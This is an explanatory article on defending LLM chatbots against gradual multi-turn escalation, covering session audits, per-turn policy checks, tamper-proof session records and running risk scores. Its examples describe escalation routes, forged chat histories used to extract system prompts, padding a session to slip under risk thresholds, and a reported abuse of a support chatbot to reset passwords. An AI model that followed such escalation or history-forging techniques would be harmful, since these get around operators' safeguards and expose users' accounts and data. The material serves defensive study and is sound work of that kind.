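# Auditing chatbot sessions and rechecking policy at every turn to catch gradual escalation

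## How a conversation can escalate without any single bad message

A chatbot built on a large language model has rules about what it may say and do. The software that enforces those rules mostly checks one message at a time, or one message and its reply. A user can therefore pursue something the rules forbid through small steps that each look acceptable, asking first how a thing works, then for the particulars, then for the thing itself. This is called gradual escalation. Defences against it check the whole conversation, including the newest message, against the rules every time the user writes.

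A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply to it (some authors call it a round). A session is one continuous conversation, made up of a series of turns.

Spreading a request over several turns changes what chatbots will do. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tests three models on the same harmful aims in two ways. Either a single message states the whole objective, or a second language model plays the user and builds each message on the chatbot's earlier replies. The conversations drew far more harmful answers from all three, including models that had looked robust against the single message. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) likewise found most of 15 leading closed models weaker over several turns than against a single message, though two of Amazon's Nova models were stronger over several turns.

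### What the model reads and what the filter reads

A language model keeps nothing from one turn to the next on its own. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to its Claude models as stateless, meaning that the developer's program resends the entire conversation with every new message, along with the system instructions, which are the operator's standing instructions to the model. At turn five, the model receives the system instructions, the four earlier turns and the new message, and uses all of them to write its reply. Anthropic is also testing "threads", where its servers hold the earlier messages and the program sends only the new ones. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so threads are a convenience for developers rather than a form of long-term memory.

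The filter is a separate program, and it may read much less of the conversation. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue filed with the web publishing system Drupal, describes two filters that receive the full chat history but inspect only the final message. *BedrockGuardrailConfig*, a settings page for the Strands Agents toolkit for building AI agents, describes an option, off by default, to check only the latest user message, which can save time and money in a long conversation. According to Lakera's *screening roles*, some of the security company's detectors read earlier messages as context but flag only new content. The filter in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reads the history specifically to find escalation across turns. The word "guardrail" can refer to any of these designs, so it doesn't identify which one an operator has installed.

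Many filters are guard models: separate, usually small models that classify messages or replies as allowed or not. Meta's Llama Guard family, from 2023, is an early example. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a current one from NVIDIA, with four billion parameters. It accepts up to three things: the user's input, the chatbot's reply, and a policy that the operator writes in ordinary prose. It returns a verdict of safe or unsafe and, optionally, a list of the categories that the text violates. None of the three inputs is reserved for earlier turns. An operator could presumably paste a transcript into the user's input, but would have to choose to do so.

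Two easily confused kinds of check matter for gradual escalation. A session audit assesses whether the conversation so far, taken as a whole, has moved somewhere it should not go. A per-turn policy check tests anew at each turn whether the rules allow the current request or draft reply. It may use the earlier conversation or ignore it. A per-turn check that reads only the newest message or reply is an isolated check.

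*Inside Conversation Defense* (Luque Pérez, 2026) describes Parloa's customer-service software, which has two filters that each evaluate one message at a time and a guard model that reads the whole conversation at every turn. Parloa's testers had found that callers could get past a payments agent by claiming that an identity check had already taken place. That claim contains no abusive or suspicious wording, and only the earlier conversation can show that it is false. The source is a vendor writing about its own product, but the example doesn't depend on the vendor's figures.

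Anthropic's earlier system judged prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement, a classifier that judges each reply in the context of the full conversation. Hired attackers found serious gaps in the new system about half as often per attempt, though this ratio is rough because it rests on 13 gaps in the old system and 2 in the new one. The attacks that prompted the change hid or disguised a request within a larger context, which is not quite the same as leading up to it over many turns.

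### Explanation, disclosure, execution

Gradual escalation has three stages. In the explanation stage, the chatbot gives the user a general understanding. In the disclosure stage, it gives specific or protected details. In the execution stage, it produces something ready to use or completes an action.

With a chatbot that only writes text, execution means producing the finished text, such as a fraudulent letter after a discussion of how such letters persuade people and then of which phrases work on whom. *TRACE* (2026) analyses a similar four-turn conversation that opened with the regulation and chemistry of a household product, supposedly for a school project, moved on to marketing tactics, and ended with a request for an advertisement that would have endangered children. It finds the harmful purpose in the four turns read together, not in the wording of the last one. The last two stages,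 disclosure and execution, are hard to separate here because a sufficiently detailed disclosure already contains most of the finished text.

A chatbot with tools can look up records, send messages or change accounts. Explanation then means describing how a procedure works, disclosure means releasing something from a database, and execution means taking an action such as making a payment or resetting a password. The start of execution is clearer here, since the tool either ran or it didn't. The stakes also differ, because an operator can hold back a draft, but a payment may already have left the bank. *NEXUS* (2026) covers such agents, including sessions in which the user gradually gains privileges or sensitive access, a pattern that its turn-by-turn evaluation missed.

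The stages of an escalation may not arrive in order. Someone refused at the disclosure stage may retreat to general questions and then try again. Ordinary users also change the subject and repeat themselves. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorts user messages from multi-turn conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot sessions. Opening requests made up 27 per cent of the messages, later requests for something new, whether on the same subject or a different one, made up 40 per cent, and further attempts at an earlier request made up about 31 per cent. A defence that treated either habit as a warning sign would therefore raise false alarms constantly.

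Other attacks skip the early stages. In June 2026 Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had taken over prominent Instagram accounts after instructions spread for getting Meta's support chatbot to reset other people's passwords. The trick was simple and went almost straight to execution. A session audit has little to examine in such a case because the session is so short. A check on the password reset itself would have helped.

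### One insurer, two callers

Suppose an insurer runs a support chatbot that can look up policies and change account details. One caller makes five requests over five turns. Another caller, whose spouse recently died, makes the first four of those requests for good reason.

| Turn | Request | Stage | The bereaved spouse's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the insurer verify callers? | Explanation | The late partner always handled the insurance |
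| 2 | Which documents count as proof? | Explanation | Has to order copies of the death certificate |
| 3 | What details does the insurer hold on a shared policy? | Disclosure | Wants to know what the couple had covered |
| 4 | What is in the other policyholder's claim? | Disclosure | The partner filed a claim that is still open |
| 5 | Change the account that receives the payout | Execution | Does not ask |

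Checking each row on its own for harmful content will turn up nothing. Insurers publish their verification rules, and people change their bank accounts. Even the fourth request is routine if the person asking is entitled to the answer.

The two callers differ at turn four in whether they have that right, and their wording doesn't show it. In both cases, a session audit based only on the transcript would show a caller moving from the verification rules to someone else's claim. A per-turn policy check with access to the insurer's records can do better, because it can establish whether the caller has proved their identity and whether the insurer has registered them as entitled to that file. But if the first caller has used the answers at turns one and two to assemble convincing papers, those records may be wrong, and the only remaining clue is the course of the conversation.

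### Accumulated risk, defined

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this kind of failure a formal definition under the name Conversational Risk Accumulation. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁, t₂, …, tₙ, and each turn tᵢ pairs a user message with a reply. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A function g gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 from that turn alone. A second function, G, scores each turn in the light of all the turns before it. The session shows accumulated risk when three things hold:

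1. y(S) = 1, so the session violates the policy.
2. The highest value of g(tᵢ) is below the turn threshold τ, so every turn looks low-risk by itself.
3. For some such function G, the highest value of G(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) reaches the session threshold θ, so a score that uses history picks the session out.

Suppose the first caller's five turns score 0.05, 0.10, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.40 in isolation. None reaches τ, which is 0.5. Suppose the scores that use history are 0.05, 0.15, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80, with θ at 0.6. The alarm then comes at turn five, in time to stop the change of account but too late to protect the claim details.

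Lowering θ to 0.5 moves the alarm up to turn four, but it also stops the bereaved spouse. This is unavoidable if the two sessions match word for word up to that point, because any G that depends only on the transcript must give both callers the same four scores. The insurer can wait for the fifth request, accept that it will halt some grieving customers, or use facts from outside the conversation.

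Whether a session counts as accumulated risk under this definition depends on g and τ, so an operator who installs a stricter turn filter has fewer cases even if users behave the same way. The third condition is also very weak, because a function that returns 1 for every conversation satisfies it. The condition becomes meaningful only if the same G must also stay below θ on harmless sessions, which the definition does not require. Mishra and colleagues in effect add this requirement when they test a scoring system built on the definition. They use 1,200 eight-turn sessions they wrote, in which harmful sessions have harmless twins on the same topic and of the same length. Matching the length prevents a program from sorting the sessions by counting turns. Counting turns would work perfectly on CoSafe, an older collection in which every harmful session has three user turns and every harmless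 one has a single turn.

Some evidence that risk builds up this way comes from inside the models. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) measures how well a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, separate attack conversations from harmless ones. The separation is poor in early turns and much better in middle and late turns. The paper concludes that the signal depends on information accumulated over the conversation and not solely on the current message. It also offers a simpler explanation, that late messages state the harmful aim more openly. To the extent that this explanation is right, checking each message in isolation has some chance of catching an attack near its end, and the main difficulty is the early turns, where a session audit also has little evidence to use.

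### Five routes

Mishra and colleagues distinguish five ways the risk can accumulate. In fragmentation, the user splits a prohibited procedure into innocent-looking technical questions and combines the answers afterwards. In conditioning, the user repeatedly reframes a restricted request and rewards partial compliance until the chatbot goes from refusing to helping. In aggregation, the user collects facts about a person or an asset that are each harmless to release but together identify or expose the target. In drift of purpose, a session that began as routine help moves to a prohibited goal through small changes of subject. In planted context, the user introduces false or misleading material early in the conversation, such as an invented policy, so that later replies rely on it.

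The five can overlap, and Mishra and colleagues say they have not yet established whether people could label them consistently. The insurer's first caller, for example, drifts from procedure to payout and aggregates policy details on the way. If the caller also writes at turn three that a supervisor has already confirmed their identity, that is planted context, and the chatbot receives the claim again at every later turn as part of the history. Being in the history doesn't make the claim true. Even the chatbot's side of a transcript is weak evidence of what happened, since Anthropic lets developers include assistant messages that Claude never wrote, and the callers in Parloa's tests typed imitation agent replies into their own messages.

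## What the session record contains and how it is kept reliable

A session audit can only use what the operator has kept. The transcript is the simplest record to keep, but the insurer's two callers look the same in it until turn five. A more useful session record also has fields that a program can read without interpreting the conversation, such as whether an identity check took place and whose files the caller may see.

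The table shows the first caller's session. Suppose this caller also writes at turn three that a supervisor has already confirmed their identity. The chatbot answers the first four requests, and an alarm stops the fifth.

| Field | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | None | None | "Sorting out our policy" | Same | Same | The caller |
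| Topics | Caller checks | Adds proof documents | Adds the shared policy | Adds the other person's claim | Adds the payout account | A model that labels each turn |
| Details released | Published rules | Adds the list of documents | Adds policy details | Adds claim details | Nothing new | Replies and lookup results |
| Verified identity | None | None | None (caller mentions a supervisor) | None | None | The insurer's identity system |
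| Permissions granted | Public information | Same | Same | Same | Same | The insurer's policy database |
| Refusals and repeats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 refusal | The chatbot's software |
| Tool calls | None | None | Policy lookup | Claim lookup | Account change, stopped | The tool server's log |

By turn four the chatbot has released someone else's claim while the identity row is still empty. A program can find this mismatch by comparing two fields, without guessing at anyone's motives. For the bereaved spouse, the identity row would show a passed check at turn three and the permissions row would list the claim, provided the insurer has already registered the spouse as entitled. If the paperwork is still in the post, the program will block the spouse too.

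### Filling in the fields

The stated purpose is the least trustworthy entry, since users can write whatever they like, but it is worth recording because a later action may conflict with it. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a set of tests for workplace agents, includes a user who asks for new banner text for a seasonal sale. The agent is about to save a change to a different setting of the online shop. Saving a change is routine, so the violation is visible only when the change is compared with the request. The auditor in these tests may use only facts that the session's history or the surrounding systems support, and must link them to the action and the rule. That would be a sensible standard for every field, and it would rule out entries such as "Caller seems evasive."

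The session record should keep released details and tool calls together. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a checker that lets an agent read files freely but adds each one to a running list, which it uses when the agent tries to send something. In the worked example, the agent reads an overview document about a partner company, then an internal financial report, and then prepares to send a summary of both to an outside contact. Before the summary goes out, the checker tries the action on a copy of its map of files, people and permissions, and looks for broken rules. A support chatbot leaves less time for this check because its reply is itself the disclosure. The insurer would have to run the check after the claim lookup at turn four and before the chatbot answers.

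The record needs each permission grant with its origin, its expiry and any revocation, because a user's current permissions are not enough to decide what they may do later. *ResidualAuth* (2026) uses 1,056 matched pairs of histories to show this. The two histories in each pair end with the same permissions and continue with the same events, but later require opposite decisions. For example, suppose two relatives may read a claim today, one because the insurer registered them directly and the other because a solicitor passed on access. If the insurer revokes the solicitor's access tomorrow, only the first relative may still read the claim.

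It helps to store what the chatbot refused and why, because a bare count of refusals and repeated requests would put many ordinary users under suspicion. These details help distinguish a caller who tries again with the reference number the chatbot said was missing from one who tries again under a new pretext.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026) propose in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the software around the model should write the log, since a model's own account of what it read or why it acted may be wrong. Each entry would include a timestamp, the person or component that acted, the approval in force, the number of times the agent had already used that approval, and a label for how far to trust the content. They cite a replay of existing agent logs, which rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps, so a monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action.

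The labels also have to come from a source the user cannot write to. In the same replay, one planted line of text defeated a simple source check on most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each tool result to the call that produced it prevented this. For the insurer, "identity confirmed" therefore counts only when it answers a request that the insurer's own software sent.

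### The NEXUS experiment

How much a few such fields can add is the subject of an experiment in *NEXUS*, the safety monitor for tool-using agents. The monitor normally checks an agent's planned actions one turn at a time. Its developers wrote 120 sessions of two to four turns each. In 95 of them the session becomes unsafe at one particular turn, which they marked as the critical turn:

- 35 sessions move sensitive data out over several steps.
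- 20 build up privileges.
- 20 collect sensitive records bit by bit.
- 20 repeat unsafe attempts.

The other 25 are legitimate sessions, included to measure false alarms.

The developers then gave the monitor a memory of four things, without training a new model: the sensitive items already exposed, the permissions accumulated so far, the number of repeated unsafe attempts, and the running cost. In one session, the agent reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and then sends the contents to an outside address. The last step looks like a plain network request, so the memoryless monitor allows it. The monitor with memory has listed the file as exposed, and it raises an alarm when a transmission involves anything on that list. In another session, the monitor blocks three identical deletions, and the agent then tries to read a sensitive path. The read would pass on its own, but the monitor also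 takes the three earlier attempts into account.

The monitor caught all 95 critical turns with memory and none without it. It raised no false alarms on the 25 legitimate sessions in either condition.

The zero largely results from how the sessions were built, since no single step in them contains the full unsafe pattern. The 95 also needs care, because the same people wrote the rules and the sessions. The kinds of unsafe session closely match the things the monitor remembers, except that none is about running cost. If a team writes a rule against sending out exposed data and then writes 35 sessions in which an agent does that, it has tested whether the program works as intended, but not whether real users escalate that way. *NEXUS* treats results on its own templates as upper bounds and leaves tests on naturally occurring sessions to future work.

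The samples are also small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for allowing legitimate sessions runs from 86.4 to 100 per cent, so the false refusal rate on more sessions of the same sort could be almost 14 per cent. The interval for detection starts at 96.1 per cent. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases with false alarms. The description of the released data gives the memoryless monitor an F1 of about 0.5, but the monitor caught 0 of 95, which means an F1 of zero. This discrepancy is unexplained, though the figure may come from another test, in which the monitor scored 0.5 on nine multi-step plans.

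Two other tests in the paper suggest what to expect outside the authored sessions, though they used individual plans and so didn't test the session memory directly. In the first, the developers wrote 200 plans without matching the vocabulary of the rules, and the monitor stopped or queried 16 of the 35 safe ones. The second used AgentHarm, an outside collection in which harmful and harmless tasks often use the same tools. Half the tasks were harmful, and about half the monitor's alarms were right, which is roughly the accuracy of random alarms. The insurer's callers pose the same difficulty when they have the same permissions.

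Another problem with applying the result to gradual escalation is that the developers attached the four features to the part of the monitor that asks the user to approve an action. This makes sense if the user is honest and a malicious document has misled the agent, but if the user is escalating, the request for approval goes to the attacker.

### Why the server must hold the record

The model keeps nothing between turns, so a program has to send it the conversation each time. If that program runs in the user's browser, the user can edit the history. The insurer's first caller could add an invented exchange in which the chatbot confirmed their identity, or delete turns one to four to make the change of account look like the opening request. The session audit would then review the altered history instead of the actual conversation.

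In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 third-party chatbot plugins used on more than 10,000 websites. Eight of the plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, accepted the conversation history from the visitor's browser without checking it. All eight let a visitor forge the chatbot's earlier replies, and seven also accepted forged system instructions. On 300 live sites with the most popular plugin, a plain request for the chatbot's hidden instructions worked 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 55 per cent when a forged message from the chatbot or the operator was added. Although the models are now old, the flaw was in the plugins.

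The dashboards of the affected plugins did not show the forged messages, and they displayed the chatbot's original greeting even when the attacker had removed it. A site owner auditing the log afterwards would have seen a different conversation from the one the model received.

Kaya and colleagues told the eight vendors about the forgery in October 2024. By December the most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved its message handling to the server. The second most popular began to log a warning but still accepted altered histories, because some customers' workflows depended on them. The others had taken no action by publication.

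The study recommended Threads as one remedy. Threads was a feature of OpenAI's developer interface that stored messages on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI shut down the interface that included it on 26 August 2026, according to the company's *Assistants migration guide*. The replacement, Conversations, also stores tool calls and their outputs, which makes it a better basis for a session record.

Moving the record to the server creates a different weakness, because the server may fail to check who is asking for it. In July 2026 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12510* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reported that the WordPress plugin AI Engine did not verify who owned a stored conversation. When the plugin's discussions feature was on, any logged-in subscriber could read other people's conversations and take over their records. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, listed a flaw in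 another plugin, WPBot, that let outsiders delete stored sessions without logging in. Deleting a session helps an attacker evade an audit as much as forging one does, because the earlier refusals and topics disappear and the next message looks like the first. Both plugins have fixed versions, and Wordfence's *WPBot <= 8.5.6* lists 8.5.7 as the one for WPBot. These two flaws do not show how many plugins still trust the browser.

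An operator can also detect tampering directly by comparing hashes of the stored history. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text changes. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) computed a hash at the end of each turn and compared it with a new one at the start of the next. For each model they tested, the comparison caught all 126 alterations with no false alarms, a result that the way hashes work nearly guarantees. Older defences that search the text for suspicious patterns wrongly flagged 35 to 50 per cent of harmless sessions.

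If the history has to stay in the browser, the server can sign each message, as Kaya and colleagues suggest. But a user could still delete messages selectively if each is signed separately. Shah and Kathrotia include the hash of the previous entry in each new one, so a missing entry breaks the chain. The server still has to store the latest hash, or a user could cut off the end of the chain and continue from an earlier point.

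A customer may also have reason to distrust the operator's copy, especially if the operator uses it to accuse them of fraud. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts, assumes that either side may falsify the record. It commits a message only together with a valid reply. A session audit needs to adjust that rule, because if a filter blocks a message before the model answers, the record could lose the evidence of the attempt. Treating the refusal notice as the reply would avoid this.

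None of these methods ensures that the contents are true. Giovanny and colleagues write that "integrity is not truth", meaning that the system can correctly store a false statement. The first caller's remark about a supervisor would pass every hash check because the caller did write it. The checks also wouldn't detect a false premise that a user spreads over several harmless-looking fragments.

### Full transcript, window, summary or fields

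Long conversations eventually exceed what a model can read at once or what an operator wants to pay for it to read. The operator can keep everything, keep only the most recent turns (a sliding window), have a model write a summary, or extract the important facts into fields.

| Form | What is lost in a long conversation | Can a user's claim become a recorded fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Nothing, until it exceeds the length limit | It remains the user's statement, though the chatbot may repeat it as fact |
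| Sliding window | Everything before the window | Yes, if the chatbot's repetition outlasts the original claim |
| Written summary | Conditions, doubts, and who said what | Yes, very easily |
| Structured fields | Anything that has no field | Only if the software lets the user's words fill a field for verified facts |

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these losses. The study placed a standing instruction from the user, such as not to delete any emails before the user confirms, at the start of conversations of about 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Keeping only the last five turns preserved practically none of the instructions. Averaged over all the shortening methods, 17 per cent survived. Asking the summarising model to look for such instructions helped, but it still kept fewer than 40 per cent of them in real chat conversations.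 A separate program that extracted the instructions and attached them to the summary kept over 90 per cent.

In another of their tests, an agent running on an open model from 2025 was told to suggest emails for deletion and wait for permission. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the summary replaced the conversation. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction.

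These experiments concern limits that users set for an agent, and an insurer's identity check is a different kind of fact. But "wait until I confirm" means the user has withheld permission, and there is little reason for a summary written to keep a task moving to include either. Length also matters a great deal. In one of the test collections, about 90 per cent of the instructions survived at 10,000 tokens, and the insurer's five turns are shorter than that.

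The summaries mostly leave things out rather than contradict them. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), a model compared 269 instructions from coding sessions with the summaries that followed and found only 3 that a summary contradicted. An auditor therefore can't expect a summary to contain an obvious error.

A user's claim is different because shortening it can make it stronger. "The caller says a supervisor confirmed their identity" becomes "identity confirmed" when the attribution is dropped. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products that store facts from conversations for later use. Both turned a tentative remark that someone had become an administrator into a flat statement every time, while a store that kept the original wording never did. An agent that controlled access then granted every request that the false status would have allowed.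 Labeling the stored statement "unverified" reduced the wrong grants but did not stop them. Naming the source made little difference on most of the five models, several of them from 2024. Doubtful wording helped more, but an attacker can avoid it by sounding certain from the start.

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem across seven newer models and seven ways of writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim ended up with more authority than its source justified. The remaining combination kept none of the claims. These counts make the problem sound more frequent than it was, because the memories omitted about three quarters of the claims from sources without authority. Of the claims they kept, about two thirds had lost the limits on their use. Storing an authority label with each memory reduced unauthorised actions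 from 16.9 per cent to zero, with no loss of useful work.

That is a much better result than Kwon got from the "unverified" tag, perhaps partly because Zhan and colleagues first selected the model that handled labels best. An operator can have ordinary code make the decision instead of relying on the model to interpret the label. The operator would also need to change the labelling policy, because the benchmark treats anything the user states directly as authorised. That is reasonable for an assistant that updates its owner's profile, but it would let an insurer's callers verify themselves.

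Both studies concern memory that lasts beyond one task, but a mid-session summary rewrites information in the same way. Kwon also tested a remedy that does not depend on wording. When the agent could look the person up in a reliable directory, all three models tested made the right decision every time, even though the stored memory was false. For the insurer, that means checking the identity system again before opening the claim at turn four, whatever the summary contains.

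## Combining the turns into a running risk score

If a session record shows that the chatbot has released someone else's claim while the identity field is still empty, a program can stop the session without estimating risk. Many sessions contain no such mismatch, so the defence has to estimate how much risk has built up. It usually does this by scoring each turn and combining the scores into one number that it updates as the conversation goes on. Some obvious ways of combining the scores cannot detect gradual escalation.

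### Maximum, mean, sum and decayed sum

A filter that blocks any turn scoring 0.5 or higher would miss a five-turn escalation scored at 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.45. The table shows four ways of combining the scores so far. The last column shows how each behaves in a long, harmless session where every turn scores 0.2, such as a pharmacist asking about doses.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Harmless session at a constant 0.2 |
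|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | Stays at 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 | Stays at 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.65 | Grows without limit |
| Decayed sum | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 1.20 | Approaches 1.00 |

The maximum and the mean never reach 0.5, so neither triggers an alarm. The operator could lower the threshold on the maximum to 0.4 and catch turn four, but that would also halt every harmless session with even one turn scoring 0.4 or higher.

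The sum has the opposite fault, because any session whose turns score above zero will reach any threshold if it goes on long enough. With the threshold at 1.1, the sum stops the escalating session at turn four and the pharmacist's at turn six.

The decayed sum, s(t) = 0.8 s(t−1) + g(t), where g(t) is the score of turn t, is a compromise. The running total loses a fifth of its value before each new score is added, so a turn's contribution halves about every three turns. A threshold of 0.9 stops the escalation at turn four, but it also halts the pharmacist's session at turn eleven, when the total reaches 0.91. A threshold of 1.1 never halts the pharmacist's session, because a constant score of 0.2 per turn can't push the total past 0.2 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 1.0. But it doesn't stop the escalation until turn five, so if turn four discloses a claim and turn five redirects the payout, it prevents the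 redirection but not the disclosure.

An attacker can exploit the same ceiling by keeping every turn below 0.22, which holds the total under 1.1 indefinitely. An attacker can also pad the session. One turn of small talk with a score of zero, placed between turns four and five, lowers the final total to 1.05, and the last request goes through. Slower decay would make padding less useful, but raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.9 would also make the pharmacist's total approach 2.0.

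### Why an average cannot rise above its highest turn

Giving later turns more weight is meant to make an average more sensitive to escalation, but it may change the score very little. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) examines an average whose weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the latest. On the five scores above, it gives 0.35, barely more than the plain mean.

No other choice of positive weights would bring it to 0.5. A weighted average of turn scores s₁ to sₙ is

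A = (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + … + wₙ).

Replacing every turn score with the highest one, m, cannot lower the numerator, and it makes the fraction equal m. So A can never exceed m, however many turns the session has. Corll proves the case in which all the scores are equal, where twenty suspicious turns in a row have the same average as one. An operator who already blocks single turns at 0.5 therefore gains nothing by also blocking sessions whose average reaches 0.5.

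Corll proposes a formula that starts from the highest turn score and adds to it for further evidence. It is for a firewall that has to decide in well under a millisecond without calling a language model, so the firewall scores each turn by searching the message for suspicious phrases in several categories, such as claims of authority. The formula adds 0.45 times the share of turns with a match, 0.15 for each matched category beyond the first, 0.2 for three or more rising scores in a row, and 0.7 for repeated near-identical messages. The firewall blocks the request when the total reaches 0.7.

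In Corll's test, the formula caught 534 of 588 attack sessions and wrongly blocked 121 of 10,066 harmless ones, or 1.2 per cent. But Corll built nearly all the attacks from sentences in a collection of single-message attacks, so they contain the kind of wording that the patterns search for. The formula caught nothing in two other collections, one of them made up of gradual escalations in innocuous language. Corll excludes both from the reported results as out of scope, because phrase matching can't follow a change of topic. That explanation is fair, but the zero detection rate is the relevant one for gradual escalation.

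The assembled attacks also make the formula look artificially sensitive to its settings. When Corll raised the factor for persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, the share of attacks caught rose from 77.4 to 89.8 per cent. Two categories have a weight of 0.3, and 0.3 + 0.4 is exactly the blocking threshold, so a group of similar sessions crossed it together. Corll says the tuning and test data were separate, but the chart of these trials gives the same session counts as the final test. If they were the same sessions, the final figures somewhat overstate the formula's performance.

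A better turn scorer could make the formula work, but only with some changes. A phrase matcher gives most harmless messages a score of exactly zero, so the share of matching turns is informative. A guard model would typically give every message a small positive score. Every turn would then count as a match, the persistence term would always be 0.45, and, apart from the bonuses, the formula would simply block any session with a turn scoring 0.25 or above.

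Corll also mentions the cumulative-sum chart, which detects when a process has changed and suits graded scores better. It adds up how far each score lies above the expected level. With an expected level of 0.2, the five-turn escalation accumulates 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.65, while the pharmacist stays at zero. A threshold of 0.35 would stop the escalation at turn four and never halt the pharmacist. However, the expected level for each user is hard to know. A second pharmacist whose questions score 0.25 would reach the threshold at turn seven.

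### Distance, details and refusals

All of these formulas depend on the turn scores, and a score based on one turn alone misses information found only in the conversation history. Mishra and colleagues, who formally defined accumulated risk, built a system that computes three signals from that history at each turn.

One signal measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening purpose. A small language model converts the stated purpose and a summary of the conversation so far into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that point in similar directions when the texts are on similar subjects. The system subtracts the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings from 1 and halves the result, so the signal is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The signal responds to any change of subject, harmful or not.

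Another signal tracks the details the chatbot has disclosed so far. A program extracts people, organisations, places and identifiers such as account numbers from the chatbot's replies and stores them in a graph, along with what the chatbot has disclosed about each. Each public detail adds 0.05 to a total, each internal one 0.10, each confidential one 0.20 and each restricted one 0.35. The system multiplies this total by the square of the share of details already released, then divides by the highest possible total.

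Suppose the insurer holds four details about a policyholder, one at each level, and the chatbot releases them one at a time, starting with the least sensitive. The signal rises from 0.004 to 0.05, then 0.28, then 1. Squaring the share makes the score climb steeply as the profile nears completion, which suits the aggregation problem because the last missing detail often makes the others useful.

The remaining signal is a falling refusal rate. The program searches each reply for words typical of refusing or hedging, fits a straight line to the results over the last six turns, and raises the score if the line slopes downward. The insurer's chatbot refuses none of the first four requests, so there is no decline to detect. Mishra and colleagues add that the signal needs a full window of turns after the decline begins, and a five-turn session is too short for that. The keyword search is also crude.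 Its verdicts on 200 excerpts matched those of Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's guard model, only 11.5 per cent of the time.

The simplest version of the system then computes

risk = 0.35 × distance + 0.45 × details + 0.20 × refusal trend.

With a distance of 0.3, a details score of 0.28 and a flat refusal trend, which the system converts to 0.5, the risk score is 0.33, below the default warning level of 0.45. The weights add up to 1, so the score is again a weighted average, this time of the three signals, and can't exceed the highest of them. If a chatbot went from always refusing to always helping, the refusal trend would add at most 0.20 to the score, less than half the warning level.

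### How well the weighted sum and CRA-Net perform

Mishra and colleagues tested the system on their eight-turn sessions, in which each harmful session has a harmless twin. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random harmful session above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.598, which fell to 0.569 when a language model paraphrased the templates behind the sessions, and to 0.523 with two more kinds of attack. Catching 90 per cent of the harmful paraphrased sessions would mean flagging 72.5 per cent of the harmless ones.

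These averages combine very different results. On the original sessions, the weighted sum scored 0.985 for fragmented procedures and 1.000 for worn-down refusals, but only 0.159 for aggregated personal details, far worse than guessing. The harmless twins in that group discuss historical figures such as Marie Curie, whose names the extraction program recognises easily. The attacks concern invented people, whom it often misses, so the graph filled up faster in the harmless sessions. An insurer with its own list of protected fields would avoid this mistake, but a general-purpose chatbot might not.

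CRA-Net replaces the fixed weights with a small neural network of about 52,000 parameters that reads the session one turn at a time. Its inputs are the three signals, the length of the reply, the turn number, the number of newly mentioned entities, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from an ordinary turn filter. It carries an internal state between turns, so it can learn, for example, that a change of topic matters more when details are also accumulating. After each turn, it updates the probability that the session is harmful.

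CRA-Net scored 0.993 on the original sessions and 0.829 on the paraphrased ones. Mishra and colleagues attribute much of the drop to memorised templates. They also trained a variant with a penalty whenever its internal state revealed the kind of attack. It scored 0.919 on both versions, which was worse than CRA-Net on the original sessions but better on the paraphrased ones.

Neither version detects unfamiliar attacks reliably. When Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two kinds of attack in the original sessions and tested it on the third, it scored 1.000 on worn-down refusals, 0.447 on fragmentation and 0.000 on aggregation. A score of 0.000 means it ranked every harmless session as riskier than every harmful one. Training on four kinds of attack helped, but the scores on fragmentation and aggregation were still below 0.5. Operators can't assume that a detector of this type, trained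 on several patterns of escalation, will recognise a new one.

### When a detector is really counting turns

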